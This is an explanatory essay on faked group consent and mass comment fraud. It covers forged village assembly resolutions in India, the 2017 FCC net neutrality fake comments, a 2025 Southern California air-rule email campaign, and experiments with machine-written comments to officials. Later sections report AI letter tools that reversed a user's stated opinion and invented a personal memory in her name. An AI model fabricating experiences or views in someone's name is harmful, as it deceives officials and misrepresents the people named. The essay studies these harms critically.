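# Manufactured collectives: fake members, Sybil groups and who counts as a community

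## How a group gets a say, and how a group can be faked

Laws, elections and online systems often give a say to groups as well as individuals. Some rules forbid an act until the group agrees to it. In India's Scheduled Areas, where tribal communities have special constitutional protection, the government may not take land until the gram sabha, or village assembly, consents. Down To Earth's *‘Not even paper consent’* reports that the state of Odisha began to acquire 273.57 hectares for a cement company's mine, although both assemblies concerned had passed resolutions against it in January 2020. A lower court treated their consent as advisory, but on 18 November 2026 India's Supreme Court held that it was mandatory and set the acquisition aside.

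A rule of this kind is a protection rule, which forbids or permits an act depending on what a recognized person or group has agreed to or objected to. Some AI safety researchers propose similar rules for AI systems, called boundaries. To apply a protection rule, an official must already know which group counts and who belongs to it.

Both points can be disputed. The cement company argued that an assembly could not override the consent of individual landowners, and the court replied that the law gives the power to the assembly. Because the land was for a private company, the law also required prior consent from at least 80 per cent of the affected families. So the assembly, which was made up of adults, and the affected families each had a say over the same fields.

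Deciding who counts as a member is just as hard. For forest land, the Government of India's *Forest Rights Act, 2006* defines the gram sabha as all adult members of a village, and the rules under it, in Casemine's *ST and Other Traditional Forest Dwellers etc. Rule, 2007*, set the quorum at half of all members, with women making up at least a third of those present. This definition is hard to apply in Katibhata and Pelanakona, two villages in Odisha's Sijimali hills, where the mining company Vedanta plans to extract bauxite. The 2011 census found no population in either village, and a law school study quoted in Mongabay India's *A bauxite mining project contested consent and growing tensions* (2026) called it surprising that officials had recorded assemblies there at all. Yet the Indian magazine Frontline (2026) found about 48 families who cultivate land in the two villages and later held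 their own assembly to reject the mine. If only permanent residents count as members, nobody in these villages can refuse the mine.

### Consent, votes and objections

Collective standing is a group's recognized power to consent, vote, object or sue as a group. Its three forms differ most in what happens when the group does nothing.

If an act needs a group's consent, it can't go ahead while the group stays silent. Vedanta faced this rule at Niyamgiri, another range in Odisha. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the mine there needed the approval of the village assemblies, and all 12 of them refused, according to Down To Earth's *The Sijimali protests raise a crucial question*. If a group decides by vote, the people who vote decide for those who don't, subject to any quorum. If objections can block an act, it goes ahead unless someone entitled to object does so, and the dispute becomes about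 who is entitled. India's National Green Tribunal took a broad view of this in February 2026, when it heard a challenge to an iron ore mine. The Indian Express' *‘Meddlesome bystanders’ or genuine concern* reports that the tribunal would not confine the right to immediate landowners, but warned courts to watch for people who invoke the public interest without any real concern in the case.

The way a group gets a say also determines who has a motive to cheat. If a company needs the group's consent, it gains by faking it. If the company can proceed unless the group objects, its opponents gain by inventing objectors, though the company may want fake supporters to drown out the real objections. When the group decides by vote, both sides have a motive to add fake voters.

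### Group agents and crowds

Only some groups are organized to form views and aims of their own and act on them as one body. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call these groups "group agents" in *Group Agency* (2011). Adding up the members' opinions is not enough to make a group agent. Suppose three villagers agree that a mine should open if and only if the streams will survive and the compensation is fair. One believes both things, another believes only that the streams will survive, and the third believes only that the compensation is fair. A majority then believes that the streams will survive, a majority believes that the compensation is fair, and a majority opposes the mine. The villagers need a procedure that settles which of these majorities counts, or their collective view will contradict itself.

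A gram sabha has such a procedure, with notice, a quorum, an agenda and a resolution, so a forger can tamper with the procedure as well as the membership. In neighbouring Chhattisgarh, a state commission on tribal affairs examined the consent for a coal mine in the Hasdeo Arand forest. According to Mongabay India's *Chhattisgarh tribal body says consent for mining in Hasdeo Arand was forged* (2024), the commission concluded that two assemblies had met and approved agenda items 1 to 21, on matters such as roads and water pipes, and that somebody had added item 22, on mining, afterwards. A village secretary admitted that the item had been written in a government rest house. The state power company behind the mine rejects the findings and points out that the question is still before the courts.

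The 80 per cent of affected families are a different sort of group. They need not meet, debate or adopt a common position; each family answers for itself and an official adds up the answers. Such a group can still deserve weight, but all of it comes from the individual families, each of which stands to lose something and may know something about the land that the official does not. In the cement case, Odisha claimed that 482 families had consented, but the Supreme Court found no evidence that the state had obtained their consent in the prescribed manner or at the required stage.

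### Four ways to fake a group, and a harder case

A manufactured collective appears to be a group, but someone who gains from its having a say has created its members or made them seem independent. There are four main ways to make one.

- Invented members: the record includes people who do not exist or were not there. In the Hasdeo Arand case, the commission found that the papers for one village showed 450 people at a meeting that 150 had attended.
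- Borrowed identities: someone puts a real person's name to a view that the person did not express. In People's Archive of Rural India's *It's A Steal*, a villager who signs in Odia and never studied English finds an English signature in his name on a mining consent.
- Real members under another's control: the people exist, but somebody else decides what they say. An organizer who holds the passwords of a hundred registered voters can cast a hundred votes. Where the accounts belong to real, verified people, this is puppeteering.
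- A sham organization: a body claims to speak for real people who never asked it to, as when a mining company founds a "hill farmers' council" and has it sign on the farmers' behalf.

One fraud can combine several of these. According to official records, village assemblies at Sijimali consented in December 2023 to the use of 708 hectares of forest. Frontline obtained the resolutions and took them to the villages. In Aliguna, residents said that at least 16 of the 85 signatories had never lived there, and the others denied signing. In Bundel, the signatories included two boys aged 10 and 7. In Kantamal, one thumbprint was attributed to a man who neighbours said had died years earlier. In two other villages, real residents signed, but they say police and officials told them the papers were for development works. Residents also describe outsiders arriving with the police to hold up posters for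 the cameras.

The officials responsible deny all this. The district collectors say the process was fair, and the state told the High Court that it had recorded the proceedings on video and that the petitioners were present. The court declined to rule on the facts. Frontline's evidence varies in strength. It checked names against identity cards, which is good evidence about children and about who lives where. But it confirmed the deaths in group interviews with 15 to 20 villagers at a time, where people may follow whoever speaks first. The Indian Express' *Vedanta’s Sijimali bauxite mine project gets expert panel nod for environmental clearance* reported in May 2026 that an expert panel had recommended environmental clearance for the project, on condition that no mining starts in the forest before the final forest clearance.

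When the added members are real, it is harder to say what is wrong. Suppose a village has 100 adults, of whom 60 oppose a mine and 40 support it. The company moves 21 of its workers into the village, and with their votes the mine wins by 61 to 60. This is packing, adding members to a group to change what it decides. The newcomers are real residents and may sincerely want the mine. The earlier residents suffer dilution, which means that each of their votes counts for less because others have joined. Each held a hundredth of the vote and now holds a 121st. But ordinary migration has the same effect, and people don't call a village fake because it has grown. A rule against packing must therefore depend on something other than whether the voters are real, such as how long they have lived there or why they came. Length of residence is easy to check but shuts out honest newcomers, while motive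 is very hard to prove.

### Why the count depends on independence

The number of people who hold a view is evidence for it only to the extent that they decide independently. Suppose 101 farmers each judge whether blasting will dry up a spring, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. This reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If 100 of the farmers instead copy the remaining one, the vote will be unanimous but right only 60 per cent of the time.

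Partial copying also makes the average of a group's votes much less precise. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, the average of n votes is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 1,000 voters and a correlation of 0.1, that is about ten independent votes. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the number can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is also ten.

Villagers can influence one another and still be independent in this sense. A villager who hears an argument at the assembly, compares it with what she knows and could still have gone the other way adds evidence to the count, unlike one who signs whatever an official puts in front of him. People are also counted because they have rights. A village's refusal can bind a mining company because the village has a right to the land, whether or not its members understand hydrology, and villages that plan their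 refusals together have the same right. That argument still requires villagers to control their own votes, because otherwise the count records someone else's interests under their names.

Computer networks also depend on their participants being independent. A peer-to-peer system, in which computers deal with one another directly, may keep copies of a file on several remote machines so that losing one does no harm. This fails if those machines are really one machine under several names. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), described this weakness and argued that large systems cannot realistically prevent it without a central authority to vouch for identities. In a Sybil attack, one party acts through many identities in a system that treats each as a separate participant. Douceur credits the term to Brian Zill, a colleague at Microsoft Research. It comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's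 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personality disorder, a diagnosis critics have since disputed.

One response is proof of personhood, a method of showing that an account belongs to one human who holds no other account in the system. It targets invented members and duplicate accounts. It does not show who is instructing the account holder, and it does not stop packing, because the added people are who they claim to be.

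### Organizing and manufacturing

Most real support has organizers behind it, and some of them are paid. A recruitment drive finds people who already agree or persuades people who did not. A form letter lets people sign without writing their own. None of this makes the support false, provided the people exist, know what they are supporting and are free to refuse.

Uniformity is therefore weak evidence of fakery. Between 30 August and 4 September 2024, ten villages around Sijimali held new assemblies and unanimously rejected the mine. Their unanimity and timing look much like those of the disputed consents of 2023. But the people named in the two sets of resolutions respond to them differently, and villagers across the hills disown the earlier ones. The 2023 records also have a peculiarity that organizing does not explain. According to those records, eight of the assemblies met at 10 a.m.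 on the same day, in eight villages, with the same officials present at each, which is impossible unless someone was careless with the times.

Astroturfing is presenting a sponsored campaign as the spontaneous view of ordinary people. The term plays on "grass roots" and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass named after the Houston Astrodome, which installed it in 1966. Word Histories' *‘Astroturf’* (2021) traces the wordplay to June 1972, when the essayist Sam Smith dismissed that year's populist presidential candidates as salesmen hawking Astroturf. Writers often credit it instead to Lloyd Bentsen, a senator from Texas. In August 1985 the Washington Post quoted him as saying "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf" about the mail he was getting against proposed taxes on life insurance and employee benefits.

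Bentsen's example is less clear-cut than the word suggests. The insurance lobby had spent more than $5 million to generate 1.6 million pieces of mail, or about $3 each. The people who sent it may well have existed, and those with policies had a real interest in not paying the tax. The following year his office received 190 printed coupons from an advertising campaign by the distillers against higher taxes on liquor. According to a National Journal report that Slovaronline quotes, senders had altered a third of them to support the increase, so those people were plainly thinking for themselves. Anyone who counted every coupon as opposition would have misread about 60 of them.

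Concealment is central to the definition in Merriam-Webster's *astroturfing*, in which a hidden group or organization starts and controls the campaign. A Sybil attack hides how many participants there are, whereas astroturfing hides who is behind them, even if they are all real people using their own names. The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* gives the example of a lobbyist who drafts an angry letter and gets a compliant local resident to place it in the hometown paper. The resident may agree with every word, and if the letter named the lobbyist, readers could take the lobbyist's role into account and still count one real supporter.

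## Fake comments on US net neutrality rules, 2017

The people who wrote to Bentsen sent their own mail. In 2017 the US broadband industry paid for a much larger campaign, and the firms it hired submitted comments under the names of millions of people who had never seen them.

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic alike. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, barred providers from blocking or slowing content and from selling faster delivery. Supporters said the rules kept the internet open, while broadband companies said they discouraged investment. After Donald Trump became president, the FCC's new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing the rules.

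A US federal agency that wants to make or repeal a rule must almost always publish its proposal, accept comments from anyone and consider them. A comment can be a long technical study or a single sentence of complaint. This process gives commenters a right to be heard but not collective standing, because they can't outvote the commissioners or block the rule by objecting.

The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. In May 2021, after a long investigation, New York Attorney General Letitia James published *Fake Comments: How U.S. Companies & Partisans Hack Democracy to Undermine Your Voice*, which found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). The industry's campaign against the rules produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for $4.2 million, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in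 favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not identify who sent another 1.6 million in favour. Fake comments supporting the rules therefore outnumbered those opposing them, by roughly 9.3 million to 8.5 million.

### How the industry campaign worked

Broadband for America, a group whose members included AT&T, Comcast and large trade associations, funded the campaign. Working under it were a lobbying firm, several intermediaries and six lead generators, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A lead generator collects people's contact details, often in return for a prize or discount, and sells them to other businesses.

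The campaign planned to find real supporters. Nearly 80 per cent of the comments were to come from co-registration and the rest from online advertisements. In co-registration, a website offers a reward for personal details and shows other companies' requests alongside the offer. According to Law & Crime, the rewards ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of male enhancement products. Visitors who wanted a reward would also see an invitation to oppose net neutrality, and the campaign would file a comment in the name of anyone who accepted. Support gathered this way might be shallow, but people would have had a chance to refuse.

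Nearly every lead generator did not ask people whether they wanted to join the campaign. Several copied the details of people who had previously registered on their sites and told clients that these people had joined. When consumers complained, the largest supplier, Fluent, allegedly lied to Broadband for America and made up web pages where the consumers had supposedly signed up, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. Other firms passed the work to subcontractors, one of which did not run a co-registration site.

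Another firm, LCX, said that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but investigators found that none of them had agreed to. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, LCX had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from hacked records dumped online in 2016. It took most of the rest, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied a year earlier for comments on a different FCC proposal.

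BuzzFeed News reporters had worked out much of this in 2019 for *The New Way To Hack Democracy*. The FCC had let campaigns upload comments in bulk, and its records showed who had uploaded each batch. The reporters examined 1.9 million comments from Media Bridge, a political consultancy that had hired LCX. They checked large samples of the email addresses on a website that tracks data breaches, and 94 per cent were in the same 2016 breach.

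Media Bridge denied fraud and said that most Americans appear in some breached database, so a high match rate suggests the commenters were real people. That may be true of breaches in general, but no other large batch of comments had a match rate above half with this particular breach. The comments also reproduced oddities from the stolen file, including a street address with underscores for spaces and a Luke Skywalker listed in Georgia.

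LCX's records from another campaign show how invented consent can be detected. In early 2017, Texas legislators received more than 17,000 letters supporting subsidies for private schooling, and LCX produced data on when and where each person had signed. People had apparently signed as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m. All 11 signatories from the town of Keene had IP addresses belonging to a Major League Baseball company in New York.

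Century Strategies, the consultancy that hired Media Bridge, said it had required a name, address, email and phone number for each person, and that its vendors had promised to check names and addresses against public databases. But a real person's name and address can pass that check even if that person never agreed to have a comment submitted.

### Who paid for the fraud

James's office did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, because it had no evidence that they or their lobbying firm directly knew of the fraud. It did find that the organizers had ignored several warning signs, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. It also found that they had hidden the industry's involvement, which made the campaign astroturfing as well as impersonation.

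The suppliers of the fake comments paid the penalties. Three settled in 2021, for amounts that Law & Crime lists, and three more settled in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

| Firm | Fake comments supplied to the FCC | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
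| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient, an intermediary | more than 840,000, from firms it hired | $85,000 |

The payments total about $5 million, slightly more than the campaign cost. They varied widely for similar conduct. Opt-Intelligence paid about $2 per fake comment and Lead ID about 2 cents, although Lead ID had also fabricated more than half a million responses for other campaigns. Fluent said its settlement covered "legacy practices" (Shepardson, 2021).

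### Borrowed names and invented names

The student used software to submit comments under made-up names, which required no list of real people. This was a Sybil attack, in which one person appeared as millions. BuzzFeed News found nearly 8 million identical one-sentence comments in favour of the rules, all with disposable email addresses from FakeMailGenerator.com. Given the number, most of these were probably the student's. Many combined a plausible name with a street that does not exist in the city given.

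The two frauds call for different checks. Looking up street addresses would expose many of the student's commenters but few of LCX's. Writing to each commenter would work better against LCX, because people whose names it had used could say they hadn't commented, whereas the student might have been able to program the disposable accounts to reply.

The Wall Street Journal later sent surveys to nearly a million people named as commenters on federal rules, mostly in the FCC case, to check whether they had submitted the comments, as Benton Institute's *Millions of People Post Comments on Federal Regulations. Many Are Fake* reports. Brookings' *Net neutrality debate exposes weaknesses of public comment system* reports that 19,000 people replied and that 41 per cent of them, nearly 7,800 people, said they had never submitted the comments in their names. The true share could be much lower, because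 only about 2 per cent of those surveyed replied and people angry about impersonation had more reason to do so. Some may also have forgotten ticking a box that allowed a comment to be sent in their name.

James's report recommended that agencies block unauthorized bulk submissions by automated software, and that advocacy groups make sure they have a person's consent before commenting for them. Blocking automated submissions might have stopped the student, but it would not have stopped Media Bridge, which used the FCC's own bulk upload system. Records from that system later helped reporters trace the batch.

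### Whether the fakes affected the decision

The day before the FCC voted on repealing the rules, 18 state attorneys general asked it to wait until investigators had looked into the fake comments, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*. The FCC refused, saying that a comment's content mattered, regardless of who had signed it. It repealed the rules on 14 December 2017 by three votes to two, along party lines.

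In *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, written before James's report appeared, the legal scholar Michael Herz defends the FCC's reasoning. He argues that false votes corrupt an election because votes count equally and the total decides the result, whereas a comment matters only for the information or argument in it. A million copies of a comment therefore add nothing to the first. An agency must justify its rule by the law and the facts, and a court would strike the rule down if the agency's only justification were that many commenters liked it. Herz adds that even a count of genuine comments would measure public opinion badly, because commenters are self-selected.

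The campaign's organizers wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One broadband executive, a former FCC chairman, emailed colleagues that Pai should be able to talk about how many comments supported him. A large number of comments can provide that cover without persuading anyone at the agency, as long as it makes the agency's decision easier to defend in public.

Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposed the repeal, argues in ProMarket (2021) that this kind of influence matters because political appointees care how popular a proposal is, and so do members of Congress, who can overturn an agency's rule. The industry's campaign also sent Congress half a million fake letters. Herz concedes that appointees care about popularity, but thinks they are most likely to use false support to justify what they would have done anyway.

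Herz gives an example from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. When its chairman, Jay Clayton, announced a proposal in 2019, he cited letters from ordinary investors, including veterans and a retired teacher. A group funded by supporters of the proposal had organized and written the letters. Most of the people named knew about them, though one couple could not remember writing theirs. Herz finds no sign that the FCC relied on the fake net neutrality comments or publicized them.

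The history of the rules also suggests that the fakes did not change the result. When the FCC considered adopting net neutrality in 2014, a conservative group submitted nearly 800,000 comments against it and claimed a "landslide". The commission, which then had a Democratic majority, adopted the rules by three votes to two. The majority party prevailed both then and in the 2017 repeal. The fakes may still have made repeal easier to defend, but nobody seems to have measured that.

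The fake comments certainly changed how the docket, the public file of comments, looked. They split almost evenly for and against repeal, while the comments people wrote themselves mostly opposed it. The data scientist Jeff Kao used software to set aside duplicates and near-duplicates, which left about 800,000 unique comments. Ryan Singel then analysed these for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society in *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018). Education Week (2018) reports that he read 1,000 of them and found that all but three opposed repeal.

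Singel had a stake in the outcome because he ran a startup and thought the repeal would hurt companies like his, Education Week notes. But bias in how he read the comments is unlikely to explain a count as lopsided as 997 out of 1,000. If he picked the comments at random, supporters of repeal probably wrote no more than about 1 per cent of the unique ones.

The larger problem is that the sample favored people with strong views and left out many real commenters. The comedian John Oliver had urged his television audience to write in, and people who write their own comments tend to feel strongly. Kao's method also removed form letters from real people. If about 4 million of the 22 million comments were genuine and 800,000 were unique, more than 3 million were probably such form letters, which Singel's reading did not cover. His figure describes the people who wrote their own comments. Opinion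 polls are a better guide to everyone else's views, and they also showed substantial support for net neutrality.

If comment counts have no legal weight, people who submit fake comments are also harder to punish. Federal laws against false statements generally apply only when the statement is material, meaning it could affect a government decision. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for the federal advisory body ACUS, acknowledged that fake comments could mislead agencies and harm individuals. But according to Feld, it questioned whether a forged name on a mass comment was material, since such comments had no real effect on outcomes.

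### Harm to the people named and to genuine commenters

Someone whose name appears on a false comment has grounds for complaint even if the comment had no effect. Sarah Reeves of Oregon found one in the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before it was posted, and another in her own name opposing the rules, which she strongly supported. The FCC offered no way to remove either. Herz considers this harm real but modest, and says he would rather have a false comment in his name than an empty bank account. He accepts that the harm could be much worse if an employer or reporter found a repellent opinion under someone's name, though few people read these dockets.

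Genuine commenters may lose out if officials miss what they wrote. Jessica Rosenworcel, an FCC commissioner who voted against repeal, said that fraud was shutting the public out. Herz doubts this, because software can group identical comments so that officials need to read only one. Comments with different wording are harder to handle. Kao identified 1.3 million that a program had produced by swapping words in one template, partly because they shared odd phrases. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) said that the fraud came to light because it was crude, and warned that AI could produce just as many comments that seem genuine.

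Fake messages also make genuine ones less credible, especially to legislators, who have more reason than agency staff to care how many constituents write. The lead generators in the FCC campaign helped produce more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and other officials. In 2018 Gary Simrill, the majority leader in South Carolina's House of Representatives, received a form email about an energy merger under a close friend's name. He phoned the friend, who had not sent it. Simrill told BuzzFeed News that he now wonders whether each email comes from a fake campaign or from "someone who really needs something".

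## Mass emails against a Southern California air rule, 2025

The FCC's commissioners split along party lines, so public comments had little chance of changing the result. The result was harder to predict in June 2025, when the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted on two rules to move homes from gas heaters to electric ones. The district regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but it received more than 20,000 emails against these rules. Its board rejected them by seven votes to five.

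The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps without banning gas heaters. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, heat pumps were to make up 30 per cent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid a fee of $50 to $500 for each gas heater they sold, and would probably have passed it on to customers. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma by cutting the nitrogen oxides that form smog.

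### How the campaign worked

Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the email campaign through CiviClick, a Washington company that sells advocacy software advertised as "AI-powered". Klink is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He has not said who paid for the campaign.

Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described their work in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people in its own database of advocates and generated more than 20,000 messages. If each person sent one message, about 4 per cent responded. Klink said that the platform had made "the ultimate difference", and that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and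 met its targets early. Such a guarantee gives a supplier a motive to pad the count, as the lead generators did in the FCC campaign, but it does not show that CiviClick did so.

In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times investigation *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick. It reported that some of the people named in the emails denied writing them. Klink replied that district staff had poorly explained the rules' high cost to millions of residents, and that CiviClick had made it easy for those residents to speak up.

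According to the investigation's original version, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger then told the newspaper that AI had not written these letters, though other clients were using CiviClick's AI tool. He cited confidentiality agreements in declining to explain how the company had produced the emails or found the people named as senders. He suggested that those who denied writing might have forgotten.

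The district never established that AI wrote the emails, and only three people disowned them during its check. Some later accounts overstate this evidence. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), a coalition of California cities and counties told legislators that the consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" people had disowned them during the check.

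### The attempt to verify the emails

District staff became suspicious because of the number of emails and some oddities in them. One email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Neither oddity proves forgery, because a platform may send all its users' mail from one address, and a real resident may sign a badly drafted letter without noticing the mistake.

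The district's cybersecurity team then contacted 172 of the people named and asked whether they had sent or authorized a comment. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about theirs.

Three denials out of five is 60 per cent, but the sample is too small for a precise estimate. If the five were a random sample of everyone named, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who would deny their comments runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. That range corresponds to about 3,000 to 19,000 false emails out of 20,000.

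The five people who replied were probably not a random sample. Staff may have started with the emails that looked strangest, and, as in the Wall Street Journal's survey, people whose names had been misused had more reason to reply. The share of the 172 people who had not sent a comment could be anywhere from less than 2 per cent, if all 167 who did not reply had sent one, to almost 99 per cent, if none of them had. The district rightly said it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

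Clevinger's point about memory has some merit, but staff could have allowed for it by also asking each person whether they opposed the fees. Someone who had forgotten an email would probably still hold the opinion in it, whereas a list of names used without permission would include many people who favoured the rules or had never heard of them.

CiviClick's own records could resolve more questions than any survey. If they show when each person agreed, and on what page and device, an investigator could look for patterns like those that exposed LCX, such as signatures arriving evenly through the night. The district has not obtained such records, and nobody appears to have forced CiviClick to hand them over.

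Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys to investigate, in a letter the Sierra Club sent on their behalf (*California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case in spring 2026. A later Los Angeles Times report, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026), mentioned none at the end of August.

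### Whether the emails changed the vote

Like the comments to the FCC, the emails did not count as votes. But the board includes county supervisors and city council members, who may worry about angering thousands of constituents. The vote was also close enough that two members changing sides would have reversed it.

Unnamed agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said the same, but in an article meant to advertise the campaign. The district's spokeswoman could not comment on the board members' reasons.

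The board also faced other pressure. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in the region and a Trump appointee, warned that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In 2023 a federal appeals court had already struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the rules' opponents, though Takemura reports that the gas company and its allies had encouraged mayors to object and spread misleading information. About 250 people took part in the board's meeting, and many of the opponents among them were worried about cost.

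Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted against the rules, said they would penalize people by making appliances more expensive. The emails may have persuaded her of that, but so may the mayors, the speakers at the meeting or her own reading of the rules. Because these influences all favored the same outcome, the public evidence cannot show whether the emails were decisive or made no difference.

### Similar complaints elsewhere

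Evidence that emails used people's names without permission is stronger in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Common Sense Coalition, a business group's project, used another platform, Speak4, to send emails about air pollution rules to the regional air district's board. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had not written the emails sent in their names. Mary Nichols, a former chair of the state's air board who wants both campaigns investigated, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the Bay Area campaign had submitted "dozens" of comments. If that means fewer than 100, more than a tenth have been disowned. The three known denials in the South Coast case are a tiny fraction of 20,000. The Bay Area group denies using AI.

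In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline, and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that officials in Ohio have also received comments in the names of people who did not authorize them or do not exist, and that regulators there have done little about it.

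### Earlier experiments with machine-written messages

Researchers had already shown that AI could write convincing messages to officials, whether or not CiviClick used it. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, tested this on a federal consultation about Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on real comments about similar plans, then used a program to submit 1,001 comments written by the model. They made up just over half of the 1,810 comments the government received. Weiss then told the agency which comments were his so that it could disregard them.

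Weiss also asked people to sort a mix of real and machine-written comments. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing. His study, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, showed that a single student could supply most of a consultation's comments and that readers would struggle to tell them from real ones. Weiss did not test whether the comments would have affected the decision.

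In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to about 7,100 US state legislators on six issues, including gun control and schools. Students had written some of the emails and GPT-3 had written the rest. Kreps and Kriner reported in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) that legislators answered about 17 per cent of the students' emails and about 15 per cent of GPT-3's.

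That small gap suggests that legislators and their staff rarely spotted or chose to ignore the machine-written emails. But a reply is a weak measure of influence, because an office may send the same answer to everyone. Both experiments used models much weaker than current ones, so they probably understate how well software can now imitate a constituent.

### When assistance becomes fabrication

In 2026, a campaign recruited real people and had software draft their letters. Paramount was trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, another film and television company, and Bonta and 11 other state attorneys general had sued to block the purchase. A group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians to warn that Paramount might leave the state unless Bonta settled. The group's website offered to help them write to Bonta.

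Rachel Antell, a documentary producer who opposes the merger, wrote in The Contrarian about trying the site in August. It suggested that she describe a time when she or someone close to her had lost a job or struggled for money. She instead typed a 14-word message thanking Bonta for working to "BLOCK THE MERGER" and save jobs. The software produced a letter in her name that urged Bonta to drop his opposition and included a memory she had not supplied, of a time "when finding consistent work felt impossible."

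Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group and the company that supplies the software, calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says they help people tell their real stories. Users can read a letter before they send it. Kelly says the campaign is independent of Paramount but would not say who pays for it. The group denies that Paramount funds it directly, according to Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026).

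Antell tested the software only once, as an opponent using a site built for supporters, so her test does not show how often it reverses someone's opinion. It is more worrying that the software made up a memory when she had given it no personal story, because it might do the same for a supporter who typed a single sentence.

A letter to an official normally implies that the person named chose to send it, agrees with it and had any experiences it describes. Software can improve the wording without making any of this false. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications, looks for possible grounds for objection and drafts letters for its users. A user may never have thought of those grounds but does oppose the building, and a planning officer can check whether the grounds are valid.

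An invented memory is different because the official can't easily check it and may treat it as evidence. If Bonta received 1,000 letters describing unemployment, he might reasonably conclude that many Californians feared for their jobs. That conclusion would be unfounded if software had invented the memories, even if all 1,000 people supported the merger and had approved their letters. A letter that reverses someone's opinion does more damage, since a user who sends it unread appears to support the side they oppose.

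Varied wording is harder to judge. CiviClick advertises "auto-randomizing" messages, according to Futurism. If 1,000 people agree to oppose a fee and software words each letter differently, their opposition is real, but an official may think each of them worked out their own reasons when they actually accepted the same one. Identical form letters don't create that impression because their common source is obvious. The variation therefore exaggerates the senders' independence, though this matters less if the official only wants to know how many people object.

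### California's new law

The South Coast case prompted California to pass SB 1159, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) provides that AI systems are not members of the public under the state's laws on open meetings, public records and rulemaking. It also forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person submitted something to a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they do so about as often as an ordinary person would.

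This ban applies only when AI is used, so it would miss much of the conduct that led to it. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the South Coast emails, the ban would probably not have covered them even if every name had been used without permission, although other laws against fraud might. It probably would not cover a letter like Antell's either, because a real person would have sent it. The volume limit applies to each person, so 20,000 people could each send one AI-written letter through the same platform. CiviClick supports the law and says it already complies.

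Agencies may use detection tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes those tools as identifying AI-generated audio, images and video, so they are little help with emails. Even a perfect detector of AI text would flag a disabled resident who had legitimately used AI to write a comment, and would miss a forged letter that a person had typed.

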